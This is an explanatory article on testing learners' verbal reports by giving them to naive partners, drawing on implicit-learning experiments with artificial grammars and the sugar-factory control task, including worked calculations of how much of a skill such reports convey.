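# Giving a learner's verbal report to a naive recipient to test what the report captures

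## What does it mean to test a verbal report by giving it to someone else?

People who have learned to do something can usually describe how they do it, and some computer models can now produce similar descriptions. These descriptions may be incomplete or wrong. One way to test a description is to give it to a recipient who lacks the skill and measure what the recipient can then do or predict. Psychologists developed this method in experiments on learning, and machine learning researchers use a version of it to test models' explanations.

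Suppose a volunteer studies strings of letters, such as MTTV and VXVRXVT, that follow hidden rules. She then sorts a hundred new strings, half of which follow the same rules, into valid and invalid. She gets 75 right, where guessing would give about 50. The experimenter asks her to dictate instructions for a stranger. She says that an M followed by an X is always wrong, that an R followed by an X is a good sign, and that the rest is mostly feel. The stranger, who has never seen any of these strings, reads her instructions, sorts the same hundred and gets 65 right. The numbers are invented, but Mathews and colleagues ran an experiment much like this in 1989.

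### Skill without a matching account

Researchers use this test because learners' descriptions of a skill often seem not to match what they can do. Psychologists study this mismatch as part of implicit learning, a term that Arthur Reber coined in 1967. In its weaker sense, the term means learning that improves performance even though the learner did not try to find the rules. In a stronger sense, which many psychologists dispute, the learner is also unaware of what she has learned.

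Reber used an artificial grammar, a set of rules that generates letter strings. The grammar can be drawn as a small map of one-way paths with a letter on each path, and any route from the entrance to an exit spells a valid string. In the example grammar Perruchet (2008) gives in *Implicit Learning*, MTTV is valid and MXVT is not, because no route allows an X directly after an M. Participants usually memorise a set of valid strings without being told that any rules exist. The experimenter then tells them that the strings follow rules and asks them to judge new ones. They typically do better than chance but still cannot state the rules, a result that Perruchet says a vast number of later experiments have confirmed.

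A process-control task looks quite different. The participant steers a simulated system towards a target by choosing an input, seeing what happens and choosing again. One much-used example is a sugar factory, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, set out in full. The participant decides how many workers to hire, and the computer works out the next output from

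$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1}$$

where $P$ is sugar output in thousands of tons, $W$ is the workforce in hundreds, and both run from 1 to 12. If the factory last produced 5,000 tons and the participant hires 800 workers, the next output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. With a target of 9,000 tons that move overshoots, and 700 workers would have been right. Keeping the same 800 workers on the next turn sends output back down to 5,000, which is baffling to anyone who expects the same workforce to make the same amount of sugar. On about two-thirds of turns the program also moves the result up or down by 1,000 tons, and the experimenters count anything from 8,000 to 10,000 as on target.

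*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which practice improved participants' control of such systems but not their answers to written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but did not improve their control unless they also had to talk while they worked.

The skill may not be unconscious. Perruchet reviewed four decades of this work and called the evidence for learning without conscious knowledge of the material "weak at best", because the gap between performance and awareness tended to vanish when other researchers repeated the experiments with stricter controls. But he did not conclude that the learning was conscious either. The most sensitive test of awareness is recognition, in which participants tell old items from new ones. A good score doesn't prove conscious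 knowledge, because participants may pass simply by finding familiar items easier to read.

Besides saying nothing, a learner may confidently give a false account. Perruchet describes a 1990 experiment in which McGeorge and Burton had participants do arithmetic on four-digit numbers that all contained a 3. Participants then saw pairs of numbers and had to say which number in each pair they had seen before. All the numbers were new, but one in each pair contained a 3, and participants chose that one more often than chance. A participant who explained such a choice by saying that she remembered the number would have been sincere but mistaken.

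### Reporter, receiver and the share that gets across

Giving a verbal report to someone else lets us score its quality. The reporter is the person or model that has the skill and describes it, and the receiver is whoever gets the report and must then act or predict. In the psychology experiments, the receiver is generally a yoked partner, a naive participant who gets one particular learner's report and attempts the same task.

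To interpret the stranger's 65 out of 100, we first need a no-report baseline, which is the score of a receiver who takes the same test without the report. The reporter shouldn't get credit for what the stranger would have picked up anyway. Measuring the baseline is safer than assuming it is 50 for a choice between valid and invalid, because a person with no instructions may notice that certain letters keep appearing together in the test strings and guess from that. In the sugar factory task, a receiver can learn a good deal from the results of his own moves.

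The other thing needed is a ceiling, the score that would count as getting everything across. The recovered share is then the gain that the report brings, divided by the gap between baseline and ceiling:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score with report} - \text{no-report baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{no-report baseline}}$$

If the baseline is 50 and the ceiling is the reporter's own score of 75, the stranger gained 15 of a possible 25 points, so the recovered share is 0.6. If the ceiling is instead a perfect score of 100, the same 15 points are a share of only 0.3. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much of her skill he gained and the second measures how much of the whole task he gained, so a recovered share is meaningless unless the ceiling is reported with it. The share also depends on the baseline. If people without instructions score 55 rather than 50, the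 share of her skill that reached him drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

The ratio falls below zero when the report misleads, and it can exceed 1 if the ceiling is the reporter's own score and the receiver applies her advice more consistently than she does. It is also unreliable when the reporter barely has the skill. If she scores 54 against a baseline of 50, a receiver who scores 52 counts as having recovered half of her skill, despite getting only two more strings in a hundred right than the baseline.

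### Why not just read the report, or ask questions?

The easiest way to judge a report is to have someone read and rate it, but a good judge usually knows the task and so fills in gaps without noticing. "Watch out for M and X" is clear to someone who has the grammar in front of him, but a stranger may take it to mean that both letters are suspect wherever they occur, and reject MTTV. A rater can also be won over by a useless report because it is orderly and well phrased, whereas a stranger who follows it will still sort the strings badly.

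Berry and Broadbent used a questionnaire, which avoids the problem of style. A typical item gave a workforce of 600, an output of 6,000 tons and a next workforce of 900, and participants had to choose the next output (the equation gives 12,000). In their data, people who controlled the system better tended to answer such questions worse. This result became a standard piece of evidence for two separate kinds of learning, but Buchner and colleagues offered a more mundane explanation. Twelve possible outputs and twelve possible workforces make 144 combinations. Someone who quickly gets the factory to 9,000 tons and holds it there keeps seeing the same few combinations, while someone who struggles sees many more. Questions drawn from all 144 therefore favour the person who struggled.

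To check this, Buchner and colleagues had 38 students run the factory for two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who had met more different combinations were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The direct correlation between control and answers was only −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. It reached −0.73 among the 28 students who remained after a statistical procedure separated out the very good and very poor learners, but that figure deserves less trust because the procedure sorted students by the same two scores. In a second experiment, participants whose target changed from block to block met more combinations than those with a fixed target (39.5 against 31.1 on average) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7 out of 24), so meeting more combinations does not always go with more correct answers.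 The worry remains that a questionnaire score depends partly on whether the experimenter happened to ask about situations the learner had met.

Having the receiver run the factory reduces this problem. The advice "once you are near 9,000, keep 900 workers and leave it alone" would help with very few items on a questionnaire, but a yoked partner who got to the right region could use it at once. Leaving aside the random shifts, 900 workers hold an output of 9,000 steady and turn 8,000 into 10,000 or 10,000 into 8,000, all of which count as on target. It also matters that the partner does the task. Since instruction improved answers without improving control in Berry and Broadbent's experiments, a partner who could pass a quiz on the report might still run the factory badly.

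The remaining alternative is to compare the report with the rule that the experimenter used to build the task. This method has probably misled more people than the others, although it seems the most objective. It assumes that a learner who performs well must be using the experimenter's rule. That assumption can fail, as it did with McGeorge and Burton's four-digit numbers, which had to contain a 3. Such numbers are less likely to contain a repeated digit, and later work by Wright and Burton showed that participants succeeded partly by rejecting numbers with repeats. A participant who reported "I avoided numbers with the same digit twice" would score zero against the rule about the 3, but a stranger who followed her advice would tend to choose correctly.

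Psychologists call beliefs of this kind correlated hypotheses because they differ from the official rule but lead to many of the same answers. Artificial grammars allow many of them. Perruchet and Pacteau trained some participants on whole strings and others only on the pairs of letters that made up those strings. The two groups then judged new strings about equally well, so a list of good and bad pairs may be most of what a learner needs. Reber and Allen had noted in 1978 that much of what their participants could put into words was which pairs were allowed, but they credited the performance to unconscious knowledge of the rules. If they had given the pairs to naive partners, they could have measured how well people can judge strings from the pairs alone. The main advantage of this method is that researchers don't have to know in advance what the learner is relying on.

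Giving a report to someone else does not fix every weakness of verbal reports. Perruchet notes that people asked to recall what they know leave out anything they are unsure of or think too trivial to mention. A learner dictating instructions can do the same. Effort also matters. When Reed and Johnson tested whether people recognised a sequence they had practised, scores were at chance, but Shanks and Johnstone paid participants for each correct decision in a similar test and found very high recognition. A low recovered share therefore shows that little got across in words, but the reporter may have had more to say.

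### The right answer or the reporter's answer

So far the receiver has tried to do the task well, and his score has been the number of right answers. In another version, he tries to predict the reporter's answers, and his score is the number that match hers, whether or not she was right. The two scores are the same if the reporter made no mistakes, but otherwise they can differ a great deal.

Suppose a learner believes that a valid string never contains a doubled letter. She is wrong, since MTTV is valid. Of the hundred test strings, 50 are valid, and 20 of those contain a double T. She rejects all 20 and gets everything else right, so she scores 80. She then dictates a complete account of how she sorts the strings, including her belief about doubled letters, and a receiver follows it exactly. He makes the same 20 mistakes, so he scores 80 when graded against the correct answers and 100 when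 graded against hers.

Suppose instead that she forgets to mention doubled letters, but the rest of her account is enough to sort all the strings correctly. The receiver now accepts the 20 strings she rejected, so he scores 100 against the right answers but only 80 against hers. Leaving out her mistake makes the report a better set of instructions but a worse description of what she does. Which score matters depends on how the report will be used. The shorter report is better for training a new recruit, but someone deciding when to overrule this learner needs to know about the doubled letters.

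Machine-learning researchers mostly have the second purpose in mind, so they tend to use prediction tests. They call how well an observer can predict a model its simulatability. These tests still measure agreement about outputs only. The learner may reject doubled letters because they look odd to her, and have made up the rule afterwards to explain her choices. Her report would then predict those choices perfectly but lack fidelity, which is agreement with the process that produced them.

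The ceiling and the baseline both need to be set differently when the receiver's task is to predict the learner's answers. People do not always give the same answer twice, so if the learner would change her mind about 10 of the hundred strings on a second showing, we should not expect any report to bring a receiver to 100. The baseline can also be high. A receiver who already knows the grammar could ignore her report, predict that she will answer correctly every time, and be right about 80 strings. The report could then improve the receiver's predictions only on the 20 strings with a double T, and a receiver who read it and scored 85 would have closed only a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction.

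## How much of a learned grammar can one person pass to another in words?

Mathews, Buss, Stanley and colleagues (1989), in *Role of Implicit and Explicit Processes in Learning from Examples*, had people practise an artificial grammar for several weeks. In their "teach-aloud" procedure, the experimenter stopped the learner at intervals and asked her to record instructions for an unseen partner who had never learned the grammar and would attempt the same task. Someone thinking aloud can say "that one looks funny" and move on, but having to instruct a partner gives her a reason to say what looks funny about it.

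### Two hundred choices a week

The first experiment had 12 groups of 14 people, made up of learners, their yoked partners and controls. The learners came in once a week for four weeks and did 200 trials each time. On every trial they saw five letter strings and tried to pick the only valid one. The other four contained one, two, three and four letters that the grammar does not allow in their positions. After each choice the learners found out which string was valid, and after every ten trials they recorded instructions for their partners.

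*THIYOS* (Druhan and Mathews, 1989), a follow-up by two members of the team, describes the grammar, which uses the letters S, C, T, P, V and X and generates 177 valid strings, such as SCPTVPS and SCTXS. Some learners began by memorising a list of valid strings, while others studied the list to discover the rules. The groups also differed in whether they kept the same set of letters throughout.

The partners did the same kind of trials with an unedited transcript of what their learner had said. They had no study list and no feedback, so a partner who misunderstood an instruction could keep misapplying it without finding out. The control groups had neither transcripts nor feedback, and their score is the no-report baseline.

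Lower scores are better in this experiment, because the score is the number of wrong letters in the strings a person chose, added up over five trials. Someone who guesses will pick each of the five strings equally often and so average

$$\frac{0+1+2+3+4}{5} = 2$$

wrong letters a trial, or 10 over five trials. A perfect score is zero. Five trials is a convenient unit because of how the experimenters arranged the material, which Roussel, Mathews and Druhan (1990), in *Rule Induction and Interference in the Absence of Feedback*, describe. Each week's first block of ten trials was all new, and every later block mixed five new items with five repeated from earlier that week. The experimenters could therefore score new strings separately from strings that a learner might simply remember.

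This way of scoring gives some credit for a near miss, so nobody can convert the score into a percentage of correct choices. A learner who averages half a wrong letter a trial may be picking the valid string half the time and the string with one wrong letter the other half, or she may be picking the valid string on seven trials out of eight and the worst string, with four wrong letters, on the eighth.

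### What the partners could do with the instructions

The clearest figures come from Week 3, when the learners had plenty of practice behind them. Among those who had looked for rules and kept one set of letters, the average on new strings was 2.45 wrong letters per five trials. Their partners averaged 4.32 and the controls 9.14. Taking the controls as the baseline and the learners' own score as the ceiling, the recovered share is

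$$\frac{9.14 - 4.32}{9.14 - 2.45} = \frac{4.82}{6.69} \approx 0.72$$

The transcripts closed about 72 percent of the gap between people with no help and people with three weeks of practice. Mathews and colleagues did not calculate this ratio, but it follows from their averages. It falls to 53 percent if the ceiling is a perfect score instead of the learners' score, because the learners still made mistakes. Replacing the controls' score with the 10 expected from guessing gives 75 percent.

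That is a large share for a skill that psychologists had used as a standard example of knowledge people cannot put into words. The partners had only a stranger's unedited spoken remarks, yet they avoided more than half of the wrong letters that the controls chose. They still did worse than the learners, so either the learners left something out or the partners could not use everything they were told.

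The 72 percent is a ratio of group averages and may not describe any particular pair. If ten of the fourteen partners had done exactly as well as the average learner and the other four no better than the average control, the partners would have averaged 4.36, close to the figure Mathews and colleagues found. Most learners would then have passed on everything and a few nothing. The average would be about the same if each of the fourteen partners had got roughly three-quarters of the way from the control average to the learner average. These would be quite different findings about language and skill, but we can't tell from the averages which is right.

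The learners also had an advantage that has little to do with putting knowledge into words. Each week included 105 trials with new items (ten in the first block and five in each of the other nineteen), so three weeks would need 315 different strings, but the grammar generates only 177 valid ones. "New" therefore has to mean new that week, and Roussel and colleagues note that most items in the second and third sessions had already appeared in an earlier session. A learner may have recognised some of these strings from a week or two before, when she had been told the answers. Her partner might have recognised them too, but nobody had told him which ones were valid. Some of the missing 28 percent could be memory for particular strings, and a learner would probably not think to dictate dozens of them.

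### What the learners said

The instructions were mostly short rules about parts of strings. Druhan and Mathews quote two examples, which tell the partner to select strings that begin with SCT and strings that end in VV. A partner can apply such rules immediately, without any idea of the grammar as a whole. But these two rules are incomplete, since the valid string SCPTVPS meets neither condition.

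Each learner seems to have built her own collection of these rules. Druhan and Mathews examined the 60 recordings that each of two randomly chosen learners had made over three weeks. One had stated 104 different rules and the other 144, or about two new rules per recording. In the larger study, learners' collections differed and did not grow more alike even after hundreds of examples. Once a learner had enough cues to choose well, she tended to stop adding more, and two learners with hardly a rule in common could both do well.

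A partner with a long list of partial rules still has to decide what to do when they conflict. If one string begins with SCT and another ends in VV, he has a reason to choose each but no way to decide between them. A learner who has seen many such conflicts, and found out the answer each time, may have a good sense of which cue to trust. She may not mention this to her partner because she does not think of it as a rule.

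Feedback would allow the partner to work this out for himself. The partners from the earlier weeks did succeed at the task once they worked alone with feedback. It is unclear how much the transcripts contributed to that success, because feedback had also taught the learners, who never had a transcript. Measuring the contribution would require comparing the partners with complete newcomers who started getting feedback at the same point. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the partners had fallen short through lack of ability or effort.

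Druhan and Mathews studied the same question in a more controlled way. They turned their two learners' instructions into rules for a computer program and ran it through the 600 trials. Without feedback, the program did about as well as the human partners. When feedback could change the weight of each rule but not add new rules, the program did nearly as well as the learners after three passes through the material. This suggests that the learners had stated most of the rules they needed but not how much to rely on each one. However, the conclusion rests on only two learners, and the program had advantages that no human partner has, including a perfect memory for the rules.

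This simulation is the closest thing to a follow-up of the yoked-partner result. No one seems to have repeated the original experiment with new learners and new human partners, so the 72 percent comes from one group of learners in one laboratory.

### What can people learn without being told anything?

The recovered share depends on the controls' score, which was surprisingly close to chance. They averaged 9.14, where guessing would give 10, so three weeks of looking at these strings had taught them almost nothing. Roussel and colleagues examined data from people who did the task without feedback. They counted wrong choices rather than wrong letters and found that these people performed at chance in all three sessions.

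They could learn a good deal from the strings on the screen. The five strings on a trial contain ten wrong letters in total. If each string is seven letters long, 25 of the 35 letters are in positions where the grammar allows them. Over hundreds of trials, the letter groups that belong to the grammar will keep turning up, while the errors are more scattered. Someone who preferred strings made of familiar pieces should gradually improve, even if nobody told her she was right.

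Roussel and colleagues showed that this is possible in principle by having a program do the task without feedback. In the more successful of two versions, the program chose a string and turned some of the string's features into a new rule for choosing strings. Rules gained strength when they agreed with the program's choices, but all rules slowly lost strength, so those that seldom applied faded away. The other version made new rules by recombining and occasionally altering existing ones. Both versions were choosing significantly better than chance by the third session.

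Roussel and colleagues tentatively suggest that people failed because, without feedback, they thought up theories about the strings and stuck to them. An informal look at what participants said suggested that many of these theories had little or no validity. The researchers also point out that people can learn such a grammar when the task discourages them from forming theories. Neither piece of evidence is decisive, and the first depends on the experimenters' impression of the transcripts.

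If they are right, the transcripts may have helped for reasons other than passing on the learner's knowledge. A partner who is busy looking for SCT and VV has less opportunity to invent a bad theory of his own. Even a few sound rules would also lead him to choose valid strings more often and make it easier for him to notice what those strings have in common. A control group given instructions from a learner of a different grammar would have tested the first possibility. The controls in this experiment had no instructions, so the gain of 4.82 includes any benefit of having something definite to do.

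### Did it matter whether the learners had looked for rules?

Mathews and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the partners of people who memorised examples and the partners of people who looked for rules. Many psychologists who studied implicit learning expected these two approaches to produce different kinds of knowledge. If the memorisers' knowledge were harder to put into words, their partners should have done worse.

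With groups of 14, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. The two kinds of learner may also have become more alike during the experiment. After the study list, both spent hundreds of trials choosing one string out of five and finding out whether they were right. That task encourages people to look for rules, and the memorisers may well have done so without being asked. Mathews and colleagues didn't ask the memorisers for rules until Week 4, after 600 choices, so their answers provide little evidence of what they could have said after memorising alone.

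Recording instructions may also change what people learn. A learner who has to instruct someone every ten trials may start looking for things worth saying, and so notice rules she would otherwise have missed. Psychologists call this reactivity, a change in performance caused by reporting on it. If it occurs, a high recovered share shows that people can pass on what they learned while teaching, but not that people who learn in silence could do the same.

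In their second experiment, Mathews and colleagues limited reactivity, the effect of reporting on what learners know, by collecting no reports until Week 3. The learners had two weeks to acquire the grammar before they had any reason to prepare a lesson. The first recording could still influence later trials, but two weeks of teaching had not already shaped what the learners knew.

In the second experiment, learners also gave instructions for a partner whose letters they did not know, which is much harder. Suppose a learner knows SCTSSXS well, and her partner's version of the grammar uses B for S, F for C, K for T and M for X. The partner will see BFKBBMB. "Choose strings that begin with SCT" is useless to him, and so is nearly everything else that learners in the first experiment tended to say. She could usefully tell him that the first letter may come back twice in a row in the middle and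 once more at the end. To say that, she must either have noticed the pattern of repetitions separately from the letters or work it out while she is dictating.

Instructions of this kind therefore test a narrower sort of knowledge. A learner whose skill consists of recognizing a hundred familiar letter groups could tell a partner a great deal if the partner had the same letters, but almost nothing useful if the letters were different. If the partner did poorly with unfamiliar letters, the learner might still be able to put her skill into words, but only by naming the letters she had learned.

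### A grammar whose rules fit in two sentences

How hard a grammar is to report also depends on its rules. In their fourth experiment, Mathews and colleagues used a different set of rules, based on paired letters, which Roussel and colleagues describe in full. Every string has eight letters. The first four can be any combination of S, C, T, P, V and X, and they determine the last four. The first letter is paired with the fifth, the second with the sixth, and so on. S always goes with V, C with P, and T with X, in either order. For example, PVPXCSCT is valid because its pairs are PC, VS, PC and XT.

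This grammar allows 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 valid strings, far more than the 177 of the earlier grammar, but its rules can be stated in full much more briefly. A learner could say, "S goes with V, C with P and T with X. Compare each letter in the first half with the letter four places later." Anyone who understood those two sentences could judge every string correctly with four comparisons.

The habits that help people with the other grammar don't help with this one. Since the linked letters are four places apart, the grammar doesn't rule out any group of four or fewer neighbouring letters. Any letter can start or end a string, so people can't rely on rules like "begins with SCT" or "ends in VV". Changing the sixth letter of PVPXCSCT from S to T, for example, gives PVPXCTCT. Every pair of neighbouring letters in that string also occurs in valid strings, so only comparing the second letter with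 the sixth reveals the error.

In this task, learners who could state the rules also tended to perform well, as one would expect given how little else they could rely on. A learner might remember some whole strings, but a vague sense that certain pieces look right would not help her with new ones. She has to find the pairs, which are easy to describe once she has found them.

The third and fourth experiments had no naive partners to test what someone could do with these reports. The experimenters instead coded what the learners said, which can undervalue a useful rule that differs from the official one. This matters less for the paired letters, where there are hardly any other ways to score well, than for the earlier grammar, where there are many. A partner could probably have recovered nearly everything from a clear statement of the three pairs, but nobody tested this, and a learner who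 has discovered the pairs may still forget to tell her partner which positions to compare.

In earlier work, published in 1988, the group recorded what people said while trying to discover a hidden concept, expressed either in words or in Chinese characters. People usually passed through a stage in which they could tell examples from non-examples better than chance but not yet perfectly. In most conditions, they became able to say something useful about the concept at almost the same time as this stage began, which left little time when they had the skill but could not describe it. The group concluded that implicit learning did not play a large part in discovering this kind of concept.

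The exception was that when the experimenters gave some false feedback, people's performance temporarily stopped matching their ability to describe the concept. False feedback makes even a correct rule sometimes appear to fail, and something similar happens to a learner of the first grammar when a string ending in VV turns out to be invalid. A rule that holds only most of the time may be harder to settle on, and to recommend to someone else, than one that never fails.

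## What happens when the skill is controlling a changing system?

In a process-control task, each choice changes the situation the participant faces next, so advice that was right a moment ago may now be wrong. The rules of a grammar, by contrast, stay the same while someone learns them. In the sugar factory introduced earlier, the new output is $2W - P_1$ plus a random step of −1, 0 or 1, where $W$ is the workforce the participant chooses and $P_1$ is the previous output. Output has 12 levels, so the program changes any result below 1 to 1 and any result above 12 to 12.

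Berry and Broadbent used the same equation to run a simulated person. The participant picks one of 12 attitudes, from "very rude" to "loving", and the computer replies with an attitude. The aim is to keep the computer at "very friendly", though the adjacent attitudes, "friendly" and "affectionate", also count as on target.

Practice had not improved people's questionnaire answers in either version, and they did no better when Berry and Broadbent asked them to write down how they had done the task. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit Learning: Below the Subjective Threshold* that many left the question blank and said they were "unable to put it into words". Others wrote things like "increasing and decreasing the work force to change the sugar level", which describes what every player does and would not help a beginner.

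### Instructions that came late

People who write so little may not see the point of writing more. In *Insight without Awareness*, Stanley, Mathews, Buss and Kotler-Cope (1989) gave participants a better reason to say more by asking them for complete instructions for a yoked partner after every block of ten trials. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the grammar experiment, which used the same teach-aloud procedure.

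Learners' scores sometimes rose suddenly, but their instructions did not become more useful at the same time. Dienes and Fahey report in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system* that instructions helped a partner only if the learner gave them at least four blocks (40 choices) after her improvement. In the experiments on hidden concepts, by contrast, people could say something useful almost as soon as they had any skill.

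A learner can improve without having much to tell a stranger. Suppose she finds that 900 workers keep her factory close to its target of 9,000 tons, so she tells the stranger to "hire 900". Her own score jumps because her output is already near the target. The stranger's factory starts at 6,000 tons, so 900 workers take it to 12,000. Another 900 bring it back to 6,000, and it keeps swinging until the random steps happen to bring it closer to the target. Her instruction leaves out how to get output near the target in the first place, and she may not notice this until her own factory drifts away and she has to bring it back.

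The delay is hard to interpret because the learner kept practising during those 40 trials. Her later instructions may have been better partly because she had learned more, and not only because she had found words for what she already knew. Still, her control of the system improved before she could tell anyone else how to control it, whatever the reason her instructions later got better. The late instructions also show that she could eventually put some of the skill into words. Dienes and Berry, and Dienes and Fahey, describe when the instructions began to help but not how much, so we can't use their accounts to calculate a recovered share like the 72 percent for the grammar.

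### A complete rule that people used badly

Stanley and colleagues also tested how well people performed with instructions that the experimenters had written. *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning* (Slusarz and Sun, 2001) gives the averages for four groups. One group only practised, and another practised and gave instructions after each block. A third group received 12 examples of correct moves. The last received the simple rule of choosing the level halfway between the current output and the target. Each group had 12 to 31 people, and everyone did 200 trials. The scores are the average number of trials on target out of every ten.

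| Group | Sugar factory | Computer person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice only | 1.97 | 2.85 |
| Practice and giving instructions | 2.57 | 3.75 |
| Twelve examples | 4.63 | 5.33 |
| Halfway rule | 4.00 | 5.91 |

These scores are low for a task with only 12 options. Someone choosing at random would be on target a little more than once in ten trials, and people who practised on the sugar factory without help did not do much better. Their scores were not unusually low, though, as Buchner and colleagues found that their students were on target on about a quarter of the first 30 turns and less than a third of the next 30.

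The people whose instructions went to partners were therefore not experts in any ordinary sense. They missed the sugar target about three times out of four over the whole session, although this average includes their early blocks. The halfway rule had no such limitation. Leaving out the random step and setting the new output equal to the target $T$ gives

$$T = 2W - P_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = \frac{T + P_1}{2}$$

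which is exactly halfway between the target and the current output. This is why 700 workers were the right choice in the earlier example, where the factory had just produced 5,000 tons and the target was 9,000. The random step can still move the output to 8,000 or 10,000, but both count as on target.

The rule sometimes asks for half a level. At 6,000 tons, halfway to 9,000 is 7.5, so the participant has to choose 7 or 8, which would give an output of 8 or 10. Either is on target, but one random step in the wrong direction will now cause a miss, which happens a third of the time. Over a long run, the rule gives a whole number on half of the trials and asks for half a level on the other half. A person who followed it perfectly would therefore be on target with probability

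$$\frac{1}{2}\times 1 + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3} = \frac{5}{6}$$

or about 8.3 times in ten. Nobody could do better in the long run, even with the equation in front of them.

People who had this rule averaged 4.00 on the sugar factory. If the baseline is the practice-only group and the ceiling is perfect use of the rule, the recovered share is

$$\frac{4.00 - 1.97}{8.33 - 1.97} \approx 0.32$$

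The same calculation gives 0.56 for the computer person task. The rule doubled people's scores in both tasks, but in the sugar factory task they gained only about a third of the benefit that a complete instruction would have given them.

Part of the trouble may be that the rule sometimes requires a move that looks wrong. Suppose the factory is at 8,000 tons and the participant sets the workforce at 900, which should give 10,000. Random variation raises output to 11,000. That is too much sugar, and most managers would cut the workforce. But halfway between 11 and 9 is 10, so the rule requires 100 *more* workers. That should bring output to 9,000, since 2 × 10 − 11 = 9, whereas cutting the workforce to 800 would lower it to 5,000. A participant who doesn't know why the rule works has to trust it when it conflicts with what he believes about factories, and he will also see it miss about one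 time in six even when he applies it correctly.

This doesn't explain why people used the rule better with the computer person, where it can be just as odd to become warmer towards someone who is already too affectionate. They may have found "halfway" easier to understand when everything was on a single scale of attitudes and they didn't have to convert tons of sugar into numbers of workers. We can't tell from the averages whether people misunderstood the rule, forgot it or decided to ignore it. Counting how often each person chose the halfway level would have helped to separate these possibilities.

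How an instruction presents the information also matters. In Berry and Broadbent's work, the instruction that improved answers but not control described in detail how the computer's attitude depended on the participant's own. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) explains that this amounted to putting the equation into words. To use it, participants would have had to work backwards on every turn from the attitude they wanted from the computer to the one they should choose themselves. People given the halfway rule did not have to do this algebra. This is a plausible reason why one complete account of a system improved control and another did not, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differed in other ways, including how much practice people had.

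A partner's low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the learner left out most of what she knew. If he gets 3 out of 10 with her transcript, her instructions may still have been nearly as useful as any could be, because people with a perfect rule got only 4. The score of a group given the best available instruction is a better ceiling for judging her words than a perfect score. Even so, that comparison wouldn't measure how much of her skill she put into words, because she may also know things that the written rule doesn't cover, such as how to recognise a random step and not overreact to it.

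### Does giving instructions change the learner?

The learners who gave instructions also did about 30 percent better in each task than those who only practised, a difference that Slusarz and Sun report as statistically significant (F(1,73) = 5.20, p < 0.05). The yoked-partner method therefore changed what these learners knew as well as recording it, an effect called reactivity. Having to explain themselves every ten trials probably made them think harder about how the system worked.

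Reports do not always have this effect. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) set out an influential theory of thinking aloud, which holds that saying what is already on one's mind may slow the work but does not otherwise change it. Asking for things that a person would not otherwise have attended to, such as reasons, can change it. Instructions for a partner require this kind of extra attention. A learner may be thinking only "try 800 again", but now she has to decide when her partner should try 800 and what he should do if it fails.

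In the sugar factory this extra thought seems to have helped, but in other tasks it can do harm. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) studied insight problems, in which people typically get stuck and then see the answer all at once. One example is a riddle in which a man dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" People who get stuck have usually assumed the doctor is a man, but she is the boy's mother.

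Schooler and colleagues interrupted some people working on insight problems and asked them to describe their strategies. Others were interrupted in the same way but did something unrelated. Those who described their strategies solved fewer problems. A second experiment produced the same result and showed that the comparison group had not simply benefited from a break. In a third, people talked while they worked, without having to explain or justify anything, and this hurt their performance on insight problems but not on ordinary ones. In a fourth, encouraging people to consider alternative approaches did not remove the harm from talking.

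Schooler and colleagues suggest that talking keeps attention on thoughts that are easy to express. Solving the riddle depends on remembering that doctors can be mothers, and repeating one's current theory aloud may make that harder. The third experiment is difficult for Ericsson and Simon to explain, because it required only the kind of talk they considered harmless. Psychologists disagree, though, about whether insight problems differ from other problems in this respect.

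Another experiment by Berry and Broadbent, published in 1988, suggests the effect may depend on how easy the rule is to find. Slusarz and Sun describe two versions of the computer person, with 24 participants in each. In the easy version, the computer's reply was usually two levels lower than the participant's latest attitude. In the harder version, it was two levels lower than the participant's attitude on the turn before. After 20 trials, the experimenters told half the participants in each version to look for the rule. Over the next 20 trials, this group did better than the rest in the easy version but worse in the harder one. When the experimenters then told this group which of their attitudes mattered, they outperformed the rest in both versions.

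Asking learners to teach a partner may work much like asking them to look for the rule. If so, it should help when the rule is within reach and hurt when it leads them to pursue bad theories. But the factory equation is hard to discover, and giving instructions still helped there. The 200 trials may have given people enough time to recover from bad theories, whereas participants in the 1988 experiment had searched for only 20 trials when their scores fell behind. Letting people finish a block before asking them to talk is unlikely to fully explain the benefit, because Schooler and colleagues also found harm when they interrupted people to ask about their strategies.

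### Remembering moves and understanding the system

To explain their results, Stanley and colleagues proposed that learners draw on two sources of knowledge, memory for particular moves that worked and a mental model of how the system behaves. The mental model is much easier to put into words. A learner can improve quickly by repeating moves that succeeded, but her instructions come mostly from her mental model, which takes longer to develop. On this view, giving instructions helps because it makes her work on the model. The 12 examples and the halfway rule may both have helped because each added to a different source.

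Earlier experiments by Dienes and Fahey provide good evidence that people rely on remembered moves. Dienes and Fahey trained people on these tasks and then asked what they would do in particular situations, such as a factory with 400 workers and an output of 8,000 tons. People did better than chance only in situations they had already handled successfully, and they tended to repeat the response that had worked. They did no better than chance in new situations, where a general rule would have helped them. It was as if each person looked up the situation in a table of past situations and successful responses.

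Dienes and Fahey then asked whether people knew that they were using such a table. Twenty volunteers ran the factory for 80 trials and then took two tests covering all 12 levels of output. In one test, they chose a workforce for each level, and in the other, they said whether they had seen the level during training. They chose correctly for 26 percent of the old levels but only 7 percent of the new ones. They also recognised old levels better than chance, but they were no more likely to choose correctly for a level they recognised than for one they did not. Dienes and Fahey found the same lack of connection when they reanalysed their earlier experiments. Squire and Frambach had found in 1990 that people with amnesia were not initially impaired on control tasks of this kind.

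If these memories work without recognition, a learner may have trouble reporting them even when she is trying to help. She could not dictate "at 6,000 tons, hire 700" if she didn't remember being at 6,000 tons. And even if she could dictate every move she knew, her partner would still not know what to do at a level she had never reached.

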